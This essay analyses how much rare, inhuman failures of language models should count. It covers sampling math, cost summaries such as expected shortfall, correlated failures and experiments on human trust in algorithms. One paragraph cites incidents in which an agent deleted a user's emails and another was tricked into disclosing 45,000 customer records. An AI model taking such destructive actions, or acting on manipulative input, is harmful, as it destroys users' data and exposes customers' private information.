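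Variable errors are easier to fix than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging requires several attempts, though, and an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment often can't try again.

### A series that nobody has published

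Both studies from 2026 found that variation between runs persists in more capable models, but neither measured gibberish or any other inhuman output as a separate category. Nobody seems to have published rates of such outputs measured in the same way across several generations of models. Without them, we can't tell which row of the table at the start of this section is closest to the truth.

Such a series would need the same prompts, sampling settings and definition of failure for every model. Older open models are the easiest to include because anyone can still download them and run them on the same machines. Doing so also keeps faults in a company's servers out of the results. Endless loops would be a good first target because they are easy to detect. If one model looped once in 10,000 replies and its successor once in 20,000, then 300,000 replies from each would contain about 30 and 15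 loops, which is just about enough to distinguish the two rates.

To find out whether the remaining failures are becoming more human, testers would also have to compare each model's ordinary mistakes with people's answers to the same prompts and see which mistakes people make too. Davis and Marcus published their 2020 and 2022 model outputs in full, so someone could start by counting the bizarre ones.

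## How much weight rare failures should carry

Anyone choosing a model has to decide how much its rare failures should count against its many good outputs. The strictest rule is to judge each model by the worst output it could produce. No ordinary language model could pass, and the rule wouldn't distinguish good models from bad ones.

The reason lies in how a model turns scores into probabilities. As *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains, the model applies a function called softmax to the scores of all the tokens in its vocabulary. A token i with score s_i gets the probability

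p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since e raised to any power is positive, every token has some chance of coming next, and so every string has some chance of appearing (leaving aside probabilities so small that the computer rounds them to zero). If no token's probability ever falls below 10⁻¹², any given string of 100 tokens has a probability of at least 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. Nobody will ever see most of these strings, but they are possible. Under plain sampling, every model's worst output is therefore gibberish.

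*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes how truncated sampling gives the excluded tokens a probability of zero, but nobody can check that all the remaining strings make sense. People would also fail a rule that forbids any chance of producing nonsense, since anyone might have a stroke in the middle of a sentence.

A usable standard has to specify a probability, a distribution of prompts and a size of loss. One example is "on requests sampled from last month's users, at most one reply in 100,000 may cause a loss of more than $1,000". About 300,000 sampled replies without such a loss would be good evidence that a model meets this standard.

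### Two assistants and four summaries

Suppose assistant A fails in 1% of its outputs and each failure costs $1. Assistant B fails in 0.01%, but each failure costs $1,000.

| Summary | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Mean cost per output | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of outputs | $1 | $10 |
| Maximum cost | $1 | $1,000 |

B fails a hundredth as often as A, but its average loss is ten times as large. In the third row, all of A's worst 1% of outputs are failures, compared with only one in a hundred of B's.

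The failure rate is the right summary when all failures do about the same harm, or when harm is irrelevant. It suits judgements of whether a model is human-like, because gibberish is just as inhuman in a birthday poem as in a prescription.

The mean cost is a suitable measure for a user who makes enough requests for the losses to average out and has enough money to absorb them. A company with a million requests a month should expect to lose $10,000 with A and $100,000 with B. But after 1,000 requests each, individual users of A have typically lost about $10, while 90% of B's users have lost nothing, so most people who tried both would recommend B.

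Financial analysts call the mean cost of the worst 1% expected shortfall. It is useful to someone who has to survive a bad run, such as a small business with little cash. The result depends on the chosen cut-off. At 100%, it equals the mean cost. At 0.01%, it equals the maximum, which is $1 for A and $1,000 for B.

The maximum cost is the right summary when a loss would be unacceptable at any probability. Since a sampled model could produce any text, the maximum depends mostly on what the surrounding software allows the text to do. If B's failures are mistaken payments, a $50 payment limit doesn't change how often B fails, but it cuts B's maximum cost to $50 and its mean cost to half a cent, which is below A's.

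### What makes a failure more or less serious

The least humanlike outputs can be among the least harmful, because gibberish is easy to notice. A reader who gets it can regenerate the reply and loses perhaps half a minute, whereas a plausible wrong figure in a contract may go unnoticed until somebody acts on it. If the wrong figure costs $1,000 when readers miss it, and they miss half of such errors, each one costs $500 on average.

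Malformed outputs still use up time, money and effort, so Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) kept them in their results in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*. They gave five models algebra problems and asked for either a direct answer or a Python program that would compute it. Asking for programs turned some wrong answers into broken programs or replies in the wrong format. This is often an improvement, because software can detect a crash and retry, but can't easily detect a wrong number.

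Unnoticed errors can also damage the user's judgement. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that bad advice from an AI can cut people's accuracy to a third and double their confidence.

The advantage of obvious failures disappears if nobody is reading the output. An agent that works overnight can write nonsense into a thousand records before anyone sees the first. How much this matters depends on whether someone can undo the damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites incidents in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta engineer's emails and somebody tricked another agent into sharing 45,000 customer records from financial services. A backup can restore deleted emails, but nobody can undo the disclosure of customer records. The second failure isn't especially inhuman, since fraudsters trick employees in the same way.

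The number of users matters too. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average.

More users also bring more benefits, so scale alone doesn't make a model worse than the people who would otherwise do the work, but it does strengthen the case for fixing rare failures. A $100,000 fix for a $1,000 loss makes no sense if the loss occurs once in ten years, but it pays for itself in 100 days if the loss occurs daily.

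Rare failures at scale are more worrying when copies of a model fail together. Suppose 10,000 clinics each employ a clerk who makes a serious error on one day in 10,000. On average, one clinic a day has a problem, and its neighbours can help. Now suppose all the clinics use the same model, and a faulty update makes every copy fail on the same one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Both arrangements have the same average number of failures, so a calculation based only on that average would treat them as equal, even though no clinic can help another when all of them fail at once.

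However, copies of a model don't always fail together. Failures from unlucky sampling are independent even when every copy has the same weights, while a server fault or a prompt that always fails can affect everyone who encounters it. The cause of a failure therefore affects how much harm it does, as well as what we can infer from it about the model.

### Drafts, medical advice and unattended agents

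In brainstorming, a user keeps the best ideas and throws away the rest. If each of twenty suggested names has a 10% chance of being worth using, the chance that at least one is usable is 88%. Replacing one name with gibberish lowers it to 86%. This assistant would fail a worst-case standard because of one output that hardly affects its usefulness.

Drafting is similar as long as the user can judge the draft. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied an AI tool that draws simple diagrams like those in project plans and slides. Someone who asked for a diagram with five boxes can see at a glance if one is missing. But users can't always judge this easily. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, cite a study in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether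 a task was beyond its abilities.

Health advice needs tighter limits because the reader often can't tell good advice from bad. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a chatbot called Dewey, which answers questions about pregnancy and young children on the website ParentData. Dewey chooses from prepared answers that staff have checked, picking the one whose question best matches the user's. If no match is close enough, it suggests other questions or says that it has no answer. Its worst reply is therefore sound advice on the wrong subject, which could still mislead someone. This design prevents invented advice and gibberish, but it leaves unexpected questions unanswered.

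Having a doctor check a model's output is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In another study that Dreyfuss and Raux cite, radiologists who received high-quality AI predictions didn't diagnose more accurately, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

A United Nations University article that draws on Schneier's makes a more general case for strictness. People who make incomprehensible mistakes aren't usually allowed to make important decisions, so the article recommends the same caution with AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a colleague who suddenly talks nonsense may be ill, and the nonsense is a warning of more to come. One burst of gibberish from a model doesn't necessarily mean more will follow, and testers can measure how often it recurs.

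A strict limit also has a drawback, because whoever does the work instead will make errors too. If a model makes a dangerous prescribing error once in 10,000 prescriptions and the doctors it would replace make one in 1,000, banning the model would lead to ten times as many of these errors. The ban would still make sense if the model's errors were much more harmful, harder to catch, or likely to affect many patients at once. For an unattended agent that can delete files or send payments, all three may apply, and limiting its permissions is often better than waiting for a perfect model.

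### How people react when a machine errs

People don't calculate expected losses when they decide whether to trust a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts. In the first, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some began by watching a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

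The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every experiment. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and nearly twice as large on a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. This was also true of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster, except in one of the four relevant experiments, where the effect wasn't significant. Seeing errors in the human forecasts didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

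The model's errors in these experiments were frequent and ordinary. In the first experiment, its forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentiles. The experiments therefore measured how people react to ordinary inaccuracy, not how they would react to one absurd output among thousands of good ones.

Later work makes the reaction look much less fixed. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced part of the aversion to a belief that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes, and reduced the aversion by pointing out that they can. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

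How harshly people judge an algorithm's errors also depends on whether algorithms normally do the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told participants about a college test in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. On a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, participants judged the algorithm 0.78 points more harshly than the officer when officers normally did the job, but only 0.31 points more harshly when algorithms did. People may therefore judge language models somewhat less harshly as their use becomes normal, even if their failure rates stay the same.

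*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies, found that people modestly preferred AI (by 0.27 standard deviations) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example. Otherwise, people preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. These figures are averages over many kinds of choices, most of which don't necessarily involve seeing an error.

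### Bizarre errors and ordinary ones

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a strange error costs more trust than an ordinary one. They found pairs of real conversations in which Dewey misunderstood the same question in different ways. For example, when the question is which brand of car seat to buy, a reply about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but a person might misread the question that way. A reply about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Parents rated the replies in each pair as equally unhelpful, but thought a reasonable person would be much less likely to make the stranger mistake.

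The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good replies followed by two useless ones. Half of the parents saw the more reasonable kind of useless reply, and the other half saw the stranger kind. The strange replies reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the strange replies chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, but this difference is uncertain because those percentages represent only about six and fifteen people.

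Dreyfuss and Raux think people judged Dewey as they would judge a person. A human adviser who answers a question about car seats with a remark about baby food is probably incompetent in general, but most of Dewey's answers are very useful. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

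Making a system seem human can encourage this. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people hand mathematics problems to either a person or an AI. The AI was better than people at the hard problems and worse at the easy ones, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 55% of participants ended up doing this, compared with 73% when it was presented as a black box.

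Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result but didn't find one. Their 577 participants watched the diagram tool attempt ten tasks and fail at one, three or five of them. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams, which would be unusual for a person, or on the most complicated ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new tasks, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids were about a cent lower when the errors were on easy tasks, but that difference could well be due to chance.

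One possible explanation is that both patterns were easy to learn. A tool that fails only on simple diagrams is odd but predictable, whereas a parent who sees Dewey confuse car seats with baby food cannot predict what it will confuse next. Anthis and colleagues suggest separating oddness from predictability in future experiments. If predictability is what people care about, gibberish that always follows a certain string should reduce trust in a model less than gibberish that appears at random, once users know about the string.

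Failures were common in both experiments, making up 40% of the replies parents saw and at least 10% of the diagrams. Neither experiment included gibberish or measured how people react to a failure that most users will never encounter. The experiments also show how much weight people give to errors, which may not be how much they should give. A parent who gives up on Dewey after a strange reply may lose a useful source of advice.

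### Unfit for a job and unlike a person

How much a failure matters also depends on whether someone is judging if a model is humanlike or if it is fit for a task. A pilot who hasn't slept is unfit to fly but is still human. A model that occasionally misplaces a decimal point in a dose may be making a very human mistake, but a hospital would still be right not to let it prescribe unsupervised. A model that turns one poem in 10,000 into gibberish has done something no poet would do, but it may be good enough for writing birthday cards. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are very unlike people, and users rely on them without hesitation.

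Whether a failure shows that a model is below human level depends on how well people do the same job. Suppose a hospital allows one dosing error in 100,000, its staff make one in 1,000, and a model makes one in 10,000. If the errors are equally serious, the model is ten times as reliable as the staff but still not reliable enough to meet the hospital's standard.
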